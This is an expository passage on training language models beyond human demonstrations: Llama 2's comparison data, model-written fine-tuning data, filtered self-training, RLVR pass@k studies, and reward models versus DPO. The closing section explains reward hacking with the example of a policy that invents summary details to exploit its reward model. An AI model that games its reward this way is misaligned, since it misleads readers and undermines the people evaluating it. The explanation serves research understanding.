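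The team stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 and moved its effort to comparisons. In a check of 180 examples, the researchers had found, to their surprise, that the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with the annotators'. Over 14 weekly batches, annotators made about 1.4 million comparisons, or 51 for every written answer. For each comparison, the annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was.

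Touvron and colleagues give no tally for the 180 examples, but their phrase "often competitive" roughly matches what the averaging result predicts. The check suggests that more answers of the same average quality would have added little, but not that the model wrote as well as the best annotators.

### The argument for comparisons

In a passage headed "Beyond Human Supervision", the researchers explain why they came to prefer comparisons. Even skilled annotators vary a lot in how well they write, and a model trained with SFT learns the whole range, including the worst answers. Its performance is also limited by how well the most skilled annotators write. People differ less when they compare answers than when they write them, so a reward model soon learns to give bad answers low scores. The model may also write answers that even the best annotators would not have produced, and people can still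 judge these, just as someone who can't paint can criticise a painting.

The project's data decisions support the claim about the worst answers. Dropping weaker examples improved the model, and data from different vendors produced models of markedly different quality. These observations also count against the cap as Touvron and colleagues state it, because weaker examples would have done no harm if only the best annotators set the limit. They fit the averaging result better, since every weak answer there lowers the clone's score.

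A figure in the paper shows the whole distribution of reward-model scores moving higher from the SFT models through successive RLHF versions, as the worst answers gradually disappear. This is reasonable evidence that the model rose above the average of its written examples, but not that it passed the best annotators. Removing the weakest answers raises the average even if the best answers don't improve. RLHF also trains the model to score well on this kind of reward model, so some of the shift would appear even if people noticed little improvement.

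There is less evidence that people agree more when comparing answers than when writing them. When three annotators rated each pair of answers from competing chatbots for helpfulness, their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. There is no matching figure for writing because the researchers did not have several annotators answer the same prompt and measure how much the quality varied.

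The reward model's accuracy suggests that comparisons were more useful when one answer was clearly better. On helpfulness, the model matched the annotator's choice 63.2 per cent of the time. This rose to 80.7 per cent when the annotator had called one answer significantly better, and fell to 54.7 per cent, little better than chance, when the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. Such a model can reject bad answers but is much less reliable at choosing between two good ones. The share of nearly equal pairs grew sharply as Llama 2 improved, so each later comparison probably carried less information.

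Touvron and colleagues support the claim that people can judge answers they could not write mostly by analogy with art. They also cite two papers in which models outdid human annotators at certain tasks, but they compared the finished assistant's answers with those of other chatbots rather than the annotators' own. Raters preferred the largest Llama 2 model to ChatGPT on 36 per cent of prompts, preferred ChatGPT on 32.5 per cent and called the rest ties. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, where a rater is most likely to miss a mistake. WebGPT's 56 per cent win rate against its own demonstrators is better evidence for the claim.

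### Retraining on the model's best answers

For most of the project, the researchers used the reward model to choose new demonstrations. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, the latest reward model picked one, and the researchers fine-tuned on the chosen answers, a method they called rejection sampling. Annotators then compared answers from the new model, which kept the reward model up to date with the new model's answers. The researchers used rejection sampling alone up to the fourth of five versions, and then added reinforcement learning.

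The training step is still close to ordinary SFT. The ceiling rises because each round trains on the best of several answers instead of the model's average answer. But a clone also loses abilities that its examples leave out. The third version, which learned only from the second version's answers, got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier rounds fixed this.

Too much changed between versions to say how much of the improvement came from comparisons. The researchers kept adding data, retrained the reward model, moved annotators to harder prompts and changed the training method. They also used reward-model scores to choose between candidate versions. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version beat ChatGPT more than 60 per cent of the time, while human raters found the two nearly tied on a different set of prompts. Most importantly, nobody spent the same amount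 on improving the written answers, for example by hiring only the best annotators.

### Human and model answers to the same questions

Later researchers ran a more controlled test of written answers by keeping the questions the same and changing who answered them. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned small models on sets of 1,000 questions answered by people, GPT-4 or Claude. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, used solutions to largely the same problems from people and from a larger model. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked former competition mathematicians for very detailed solutions to 50 problems, and had QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, solve the same ones.

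| Study | Student and test | No fine-tuning (%) | Human solutions (%) | Model solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Mistral 7B, school mathematics | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 |
| Ren and colleagues | Mistral 7B, competition algebra | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 |
| Chandra and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, competition mathematics | 17 | 17 | 23 |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, recent competitions | 5.4 | 3.9 to 5.5 | 19.3 |

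The Gemma and Qwen models had worked examples in the prompt when tested without fine-tuning. In all four cases, fine-tuning on the human solutions added little or nothing to what the student model could already do.

The demonstrator ceiling can't explain this, because the human solutions in the standard datasets are correct and an exact clone of their writers would score close to 100 per cent. The students scored far below that because they could learn only so much from a modest number of examples.

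Ren and colleagues think that models learn better from text that resembles their own. They measure this by perplexity, which for an answer of $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Answers by other language models had much lower perplexity than human answers. To separate style from content, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, then sorted the versions by perplexity. On school mathematics, Mistral reached 60.0 per cent with the lower-perplexity versions and 54.7 per cent with the higher-perplexity ones. GPT-4's expanded versions of the human solutions were longer than its own answers but worked less well, so length was not the explanation.

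Some of this gain doesn't require a stronger teacher. People supplied the mathematics, and Mistral rewrote their solutions in its own style. The researchers kept the 74 per cent of rewrites that still had the right answer, and accuracy rose from 43.4 to 51.0 per cent.

Chandra and colleagues found that even model solutions with wrong final answers could be better training data than correct human ones. An exact clone of such solutions would score zero, but the Gemma student trained on them scored 19 per cent on competition mathematics, compared with 17 per cent when trained on human solutions. This is probably because a solution with one slip can still contain many good steps. In a sample of ten wrong solutions by the larger Gemma model, six had only minor problems, while four of ten solutions with right answers were fundamentally flawed. The final answer is therefore a poor measure of a solution's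 value as training data. Correctness still mattered, since the student scored only 8 per cent when trained on solutions that were wrong throughout.

Paraphrasing the human solutions raised a nine-billion-parameter student model's score from 30 to 37 per cent, compared with 34 per cent when it was trained on the larger model's own correct solutions. But paraphrasing lowered perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87 in the one case where the researchers report it. That drop seems small for such a gain, so the paraphrases may also have been clearer.

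It is also not enough for the solutions to come from a model. Du and colleagues trained the student on thousands of solutions by an ordinary Qwen model, and it reached only 11 to 12 per cent. The mathematicians revised their solutions three times, adding false starts and simple special cases, but the results did not improve. Something in the reasoning model's long solutions was hard to reproduce on purpose. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the researchers could choose from 512 attempts by the reasoning model at each problem, and both teacher and student came from the Qwen family.

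Models can also learn best from text that people don't like to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that three of four student models learned best from the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, while users rated that reasoning the hardest to interpret. Chen and colleagues' strawberry-picking robot showed a similar mismatch.

Model-written answers don't always win by such margins, and the choice of model and prompt also matters. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) found that no single way of producing answers was best for every task. *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) describes models that gave more correct feedback on code after fine-tuning on students' comments, some of which were wrong. Nearly all of this evidence concerns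 tasks with checkable answers, so we can infer much less from it about advice or essays. For summaries, Scheurer and colleagues found only a small difference between fine-tuning on paid writers' work and on a model's revisions.

### Copying a stronger model

Developers of open datasets have largely stopped asking people to write responses. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve earlier datasets, only two of which have responses written by people. The official SFT recipe for OLMo 2, an open model, includes conversations with replies written by GPT models. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026), a model writes five candidate responses to each prompt and another model picks the best.

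There are exceptions. Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, released one version of their French and English model under the label "human-data". *FineInstructions* (2026) turns ordinary documents into question-and-answer pairs made up mostly of human-written text, and uses a judge model to discard the poor ones. Companies rarely publish their fine-tuning data, even for models that anyone can download, so commercial practice is harder to establish.

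A model that copies GPT-4 has a better demonstrator, but it is still a clone, so the averaging argument applies with the teacher's average score in place of the writers'. Ma and colleagues paired 453,000 human-written prompts with responses by Llama 3.1 405B, which scores 8.33 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations marked by GPT-4. The best of the four students trained on these pairs scored 7.10. When Gemma 2 27B was the teacher, it scored 7.89 and its best student scored 6.92. These results show how far a student can fall short, but they don't rule out better students, because the ones tested were much smaller than their teachers. Greedy sampling or a stronger pretrained student can lift a clone above its teacher, as they can with human demonstrators.

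Copying can still add a great deal to what a student model can do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares a small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning with one fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. Only the fine-tuned model, which had learned new ways of reasoning from R1, could solve problems that the original model could not solve even over many attempts.

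The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to copy, so it needs another way to improve. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) explains that the developers of R1 and several other models alternate between reinforcement learning and SFT. They train a model by reinforcement learning, have it write solutions, fine-tune the original model on those solutions, and begin reinforcement learning again from this better starting point. The information about quality comes from the reward, and SFT transfers what the model learned from it. Meta similarly fine-tuned its smaller Llama 2 models on selected answers from the largest one.

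People can still contribute by writing prompts, and by writing reference answers for model judges. With the same teacher and the same number of examples, Ma and colleagues' student scored 6.20 with human-written prompts and 5.61 with model-written ones. *HREF* (2024) finds that model judges agree with people more often when given a human-written answer than when given one by GPT-4 Turbo.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

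Another approach keeps the human data but estimates how reliable each annotator is. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) adapts to language models a method that Beliaev and colleagues had used to estimate demonstrators' expertise. It replaces actions with labels, and the ideal policy with the model's own prediction $P_\theta$. Training estimates a reliability $\beta_i$ for each annotator $i$ along with the model.

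Suppose there are $K = 4$ options and the model gives an annotator's choice a probability of 0.1. The strength with which this label pulls the model's probability upwards is

$$\frac{\beta_i}{\beta_i P_\theta + (1-\beta_i)/K}.$$

The pull is 7.8 for an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 and 0.4 for one with a reliability of 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning would give both a pull of 10.

On three sets of real labels from annotators of unequal quality, the method beat every alternative, including majority voting, in all 12 settings. Its average lead over the best alternative was 2.9 percentage points. The researchers had combined the most and least accurate annotators, which makes reliability easier to detect than in an ordinary pool. In simulations, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 settings, and it still helped when annotators made consistent errors instead of random ones.

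The method needs a fixed list of labels, so it could not have sorted Meta's 27,540 written answers. It also assumes that a bad annotator picks labels at random, whereas a weak writer's answer is usually fluent and on topic, and may differ from a good one only in leaving out the point that mattered.

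## Mathematics solutions written by the model and filtered by a checker

In mathematics, a program can check a final answer against an answer key, so a model can produce its own demonstrations. The model samples several solutions to each problem, the program discards those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest by ordinary SFT. The improved model then writes the next batch. Meta's rejection sampling for Llama 2 worked much the same way, but with a reward model instead of an answer key.

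STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) was an early version of this loop. According to *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), STaR generated one solution per problem by greedy decoding. If that solution was wrong, STaR gave the model the correct answer and asked for a solution that led to it. When Singh and colleagues tried such hints, they got many more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer can't detect.

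Google DeepMind's version used larger models and random sampling. PaLM 2 models wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory coding problems. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. In each round they fine-tuned the original pretrained model, because continuing from the previous round's model gave worse results on a related coding test.

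Accuracy on new MATH problems rose by about 6 percentage points for both the smaller and the larger model. The larger model reached 41.0 per cent after two rounds and 41.9 after three. One round with three times as many samples gave 40.3 per cent, so adding rounds helped more than drawing more samples in the first. On the coding problems, a second round lowered accuracy, probably because the model had overfitted to a small set of problems.

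Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions also worked better than fine-tuning on human ones. The first comparison was uneven because the model supplied up to ten solutions per problem and the dataset only one. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the roughly 5,000 problems that the model had solved at least once, using one solution per problem from each source. The model's solutions still gave better results. The human solutions came with the dataset, so the test does not show how well solutions written to teach a model would have worked. The mathematicians in Du and colleagues' study tried writing solutions for that purpose, without success.

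Singh and colleagues suggest that a model's own solutions are closer to what it would write anyway, which is also Ren and colleagues' explanation. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes how training on text unlike the model's own could do harm. The cloning loss has the strongest effect on tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, so a few such tokens in a human solution can dominate an update. Multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability removes this effect, and on one set of mathematics models it produced gains several times larger than those from plain SFT.

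A smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own, so the solutions need not come from the model being trained. People still supplied the problems, the answer key and a few worked examples for the prompt.

*CUA-Master* (2026) still uses the loop to train agents that operate a computer. It fine-tunes on checked attempts, restarting from the same base model each time, and adds reinforcement learning when progress levels off.

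### Cloning a better distribution

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the current model writes solution $y$ to problem $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The solutions that pass the check follow the distribution

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,r(x,y')}.$$

If the model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, an exact clone of all its solutions would also succeed 20 per cent of the time, while an exact clone of only the solutions that pass the checker would always succeed. The averaging result still holds, but every solution in the average has passed the check. As with correct human solutions, the limit is then how much the model can copy from the solutions and carry over to new problems.

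Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, relate filtered cloning to the goal of maximising expected reward. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the policy that produced the samples and $\pi_\theta$ for the one in training. The expected reward of $\pi_\theta$ is an average over the old samples, each weighted by how much more probable it has become:

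$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right].$$

This requires that $\pi_\theta$ never produces anything that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ could not. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

Since $R$ is 0 for every discarded sample and 1 for every kept sample, the first term on the right is the log-probability of the successful samples, multiplied by the share that succeeded. Minimising the cloning loss on filtered data therefore maximises a lower bound on expected reward. The two sides are equal at the start of training, when the two policies are the same, and the bound loosens as the policies diverge.

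Qin and Springenberg illustrate the resulting problem with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. A policy that pulls each equally often earns 0.75 on average. Two-thirds of its successful pulls are on the right lever, so a clone of them pulls right two-thirds of the time and earns 0.83. Pulling right more often would increase the reward but lower the bound, because the filtered data exclude the left lever's failures.

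Repeating the loop overcomes this limit. Each round doubles the odds of pulling right, so the average reward rises to 0.90 after the second round and 0.94 after the third. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues more generally that training only on successes keeps a model close to the one that produced them, which limits its progress until it draws new samples.

Qin and Springenberg instead reweight the successes during training. They multiply each example's term in the loss by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is now a slightly older copy of the policy being trained. As the policy comes to favour the right-hand lever, successful pulls of that lever count for more, until the policy always pulls it. These weights can become enormous for long texts, so they limit their size.

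A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 1,000 worked solutions scored 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024 with reweighting and 56.7 per cent with plain supervised fine-tuning. On a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 64.1 and 60.6 per cent, and on MATH problems they were nearly equal. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain amounts to three more correct answers. The solutions came from another model whose probabilities the researchers could not compute. They used the starting model's probabilities instead, so the weights were not quite the ones in the derivation.

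### What correct demonstrations leave out

Even a demonstrator who is always right may not provide enough information. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers questions with several acceptable answers, where the learner has to give only one.

Suppose there are two possible marking rules. Under the first, only "0" is correct, and under the second, both "0" and "1" are. The first rule is true, so every demonstration answers "0", which fits both rules. Suppose also that a learner considers every policy that is always correct under at least one of the rules, and chooses one that makes the demonstrations most probable. It will answer "0" to questions it has seen, but it may answer "1" to new ones, however many demonstrations it has.

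Restricting the learner to policies that choose evenly among the correct answers can also fail. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 answers, a rival rule accepts 10, and the demonstrator always gives the only answer that both accept. That answer has a probability of 1/10 under the rival's policy and 1/11 under the true rule's, so the learner picks the rival and is right only 10 per cent of the time.

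Joshi and colleagues propose a different learner, similar to Syed and Schapire's, which requires only that the true marking rule belong to a limited set. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rules in that set. It comes close to the demonstrator's score but is not guaranteed to beat it.

These failures are worst cases, in which nothing else favours one answer. A pretrained network that had seen only "0" would probably keep answering "0". But in the first example, if the learner tries "1" once and the checker marks it wrong, that result rules out the second rule. Filtered cloning discards the result, while reinforcement learning can use it.

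### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also has the model write solutions and a program check them, but it can learn from the failures too. A common method, GRPO, compares each solution's reward $r_i$ with those of the other solutions to the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two solutions out of ten are correct, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct solution gets a normalised score of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Training then makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Each solution gets a single score for all its tokens, whereas in on-policy distillation a teacher model scores every token.

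The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025), applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with no SFT and no human-written solutions. DeepSeek reported that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training, and that taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, a later model trained with both reinforcement learning and SFT, scored 79.8 per cent.

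R1-Zero was trained without supervised fine-tuning, so the writers of fine-tuning responses can't have limited its performance. But people wrote much of its pretraining text, and it could already solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning began.

### What the starting model has to be able to do

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one correct solution in $k$ tries is

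$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Success rate per try | 16 tries | 256 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 23% | 64% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, 16 samples will almost always include a correct solution. Filtered cloning has nothing to copy if the model's success rate is zero, however many samples it generates. In GRPO, if every solution to a problem is wrong, each one's reward equals the group mean, so none of them affects training. The model can still improve on that problem indirectly, by learning from easier ones until it occasionally succeeds.

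### Whether training adds abilities or only makes them more frequent

Researchers test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by comparing a model's pass@k before and after training. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If training adds abilities, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original when both have hundreds of tries. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up.

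Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran such tests with up to 1,024 tries in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. As the number of tries rose, the original models caught up with the trained ones and then overtook them on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

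| Training steps | Solved in one try (%) | Solved in 256 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, the original version of a similar model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a block of programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the original had not solved. Five other reinforcement-learning methods gave results similar to GRPO's.

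Lucky guesses could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would have about a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without any working, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The original model had solved seven of these, at least five of them with a valid solution. The pattern was the same for programming problems, where unit tests are much harder to pass by luck.

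The claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the original model is less well supported. The original model gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, but the paper checked this on only two problems. The limit applies only to learning from a model's own samples, not to copying a stronger model such as R1.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. The rate at which pass@k rises with a problem's success rate is

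$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

Training usually draws about eight solutions per problem. If one of the eight is correct, that suggests a success rate near 1/8, and the model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 tries without further training. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's solutions less varied, which can stop it from solving other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, or nearly 29 passes through their 2,000 problems, so their later results may partly reflect the same overtraining.

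Yuan and colleagues then followed the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, while the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. But 256 failures are weak evidence that the original model could not solve a problem, because a model with a 0.1 per cent success rate has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256 tries. The original model would probably have solved some of these problems if tested again.

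In a second, more direct experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight solutions were wrong. With no correct solutions to reward, training only made the wrong ones less likely, which left more probability for others. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on the difficult benchmarks. An all-wrong batch can therefore still be useful if the method penalises failures outright instead of comparing them with the average.

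A refined version of this method matched or beat the original model's pass@256 on four benchmarks. On three, the difference was at most 0.4 points. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it solved 19 of 30 problems and the original solved 16. The experiments show that pass@256 need not fall, but they used seven-billion-parameter models and one training set, so they are only modest evidence of new abilities.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT on correct solutions to the same questions came first, reinforcement learning mostly raised pass@1. The proposed explanation is that SFT had already trained the model on those solutions, so there was less left to discover. But Yue and colleagues often saw the original model overtake the RL-trained one only after tens or hundreds of tries,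 so a test that stops at 32 could miss this.

*Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of problems so that solving the second depends on the first. A four-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69 per cent accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40 per cent when trained on the separate problems. The model may have learned a general way of combining skills, much as Abreu and colleagues' model combined facts from different experts. However, both accuracies are averages over eight tries, so they do not show whether the model could already solve the chains occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) did compare results over many tries, on tasks that combine familiar instructions in new ways, and found that training mainly improved the first answer.

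*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without an outside source of exploration, ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the original model already samples. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* reported a result of this kind, in which training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

Bangera and Gupta (2026) reach the same conclusion in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, but their numbers are less clear. They followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints on school mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They take the high starting pass@256 as proof that the knowledge was already there, yet the trained model solved more problems than the original even with 256 tries. Their stronger evidence is that simple classifiers could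 detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activations about equally well throughout training, which suggests that the model's ability to recognise mistakes had hardly changed.

For most users, it matters little whether training gives a model a new ability or makes an existing one much more reliable. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries is of little use without a checker, while one that solves it half the time is useful. Both sides agree that training can greatly increase single-try accuracy, enough for a model to surpass the average of its own earlier solutions.

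Researchers disagree about how far this process can go. Nearly all the direct tests used models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on problems that people had already solved. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof goes beyond existing human work, but it does not show which training method was responsible.

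## Why a learned judge helps and how its errors limit the model

An answer key gives a model information that it lacks. A reward model learns about quality only from human comparisons, so it can't add information to them and can lose some. Yet training a policy against a reward model often works better than training it directly on those comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

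The direct route is DPO, which treats the policy as its own reward model. Suppose reinforcement learning maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for departing from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

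$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two answers. DPO puts the first term into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the comparisons without generating new answers. Swamy and colleagues prove that, for any number of comparisons, both routes lead to the same policy if the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards and training always finds the best fit.

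### A controlled comparison

To see where practice departs from this result, they trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO for both routes to keep the training algorithm the same. On the direct route, the policy trained on the human comparisons. On the other, a reward model ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the policy trained on the best and worst of them. The reward model started from the same supervised model as the policy and learned from the same human comparisons.

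With GPT-4o as the evaluator, training through the reward model gave a win rate 10 to 12 points higher. The gap was about the same with smaller parts of the dataset. A round of training with the reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the human comparisons did.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) finds a similar advantage on other tasks. DPO on the model's current answers raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, by 56.6 per cent compared with DPO on a fixed set of answers. Using answers from a slightly older version of the model worked about as well.

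Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap.

| Proposed advantage of the reward model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the policy closer to the starting model | Use the same penalty on both routes | The gap remained |
| Extra examples make a good policy easier to find | Nearly triple the number of posts with ranked summaries | Almost no further improvement |
| It can learn from more varied data | Use only summaries by the supervised model | A round with the reward model still improved the DPO policy |
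| It generalises better to new summaries | Compare it with the DPO policy used as a judge | It did, but it was also more accurate on familiar kinds of summary |

Variety may still account for part of the gap, because in the third test, which used the narrower data, training the supervised model through the reward model only matched DPO. Swamy and colleagues also wanted to know why, in the fourth result, one judge was better even on familiar summaries when both had the same starting weights and the same data.

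They also considered whether a model simply learns more from its own answers. But a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels those answers, so this explanation does not identify the source of the extra benefit.

### Judging as the easier task

Their preferred explanation is that a good judge is often simpler than a good policy. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without going through a wall, and a few ranked routes could teach it to do that. A policy has to choose the right turn at every junction, and learning this takes examples from all over the maze.

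Neural networks seem to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones. If judging is simpler than writing, the comparisons may be enough to learn a good judge but not to learn a good writer directly. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that this judge scores highly, which takes computation but no further human data. This is consistent with the rule that processing can't create information, because favouring simple judges amounts to an assumption about the task, which helps when it is correct.

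One result suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

Swamy and colleagues also checked whether the reward model's advantage would disappear when judging was about as hard as writing. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which involve so few decisions that writing a good one is hardly more complicated than recognising one. A round with the reward model raised the DPO policy's win rate by only about 1 point.

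The other test scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in the human reference. A perfect judge would need the reference for every post, and copying that reference would then give the best summary. The reward model gave no improvement in this test, although another pass of DPO helped slightly.

Both results fit the explanation, but each test also changed something else. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the references for new posts, so it may have been a poor judge, and a poor judge would help little under any of the explanations. The theory also predicts that the gap closes with enough comparisons. It did not shrink in these experiments, and the researchers suggest that the dataset was far too small for that.

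### A challenge to the explanation

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the idea that a DPO policy is a worse judge because it also has to learn to write. They prove that it can judge perfectly without learning to write. If $C(x)$ is the set of correct answers to a prompt, the policy can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one even when

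$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x)\,e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

When $\delta/\beta = 2$, the right-hand factor is 7.4. A model that originally wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore become a perfect judge and still write a correct answer only about seven times in a billion.

The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a one-billion-parameter model trained with DPO distinguished them correctly 99.3 per cent of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model. But the DPO model generated no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

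Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference between the judges to how much each relies on exact wording. An ordinary reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation, which can be similar for two answers that mean the same thing. A DPO model scores an answer from the probability of its exact tokens, so raising one answer's score can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. Across six language models, ordinary reward models did better on paraphrased and translated answers. On mathematics and code, which neither judge had trained on, the DPO models did as well or better.

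This weakens Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why the reward model is the more accurate judge, but it does less damage to the broader claim that judging is easier to learn than writing. The Hamiltonian model illustrates that claim, since direct training on comparisons taught it to recognise valid routes but not to produce them.

Another possible cause is that real models can't represent the ideal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that in that case RLHF can still find the best policy the model can represent, while DPO may find a worse one.

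The advantage of judging over writing also depends on the subject. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models verify facts better than they produce them, but only when their exposure to the data falls within a certain range. It also discusses earlier work on other tasks in which models produced answers better than they verified them. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will judge a task better than it performs it.

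### Optimising too hard against a reward model

Even a good reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained on its scores can learn to exploit them. Suppose a reward model gives half a point for each detail in a summary and can't tell true details from invented ones. A post contains four details worth mentioning. As the policy adds them, the score rises from 0 to 2 and the summary gets better. After that, the policy can raise its score only by inventing details, so a summary with eight details scores 4 but misleads the reader.

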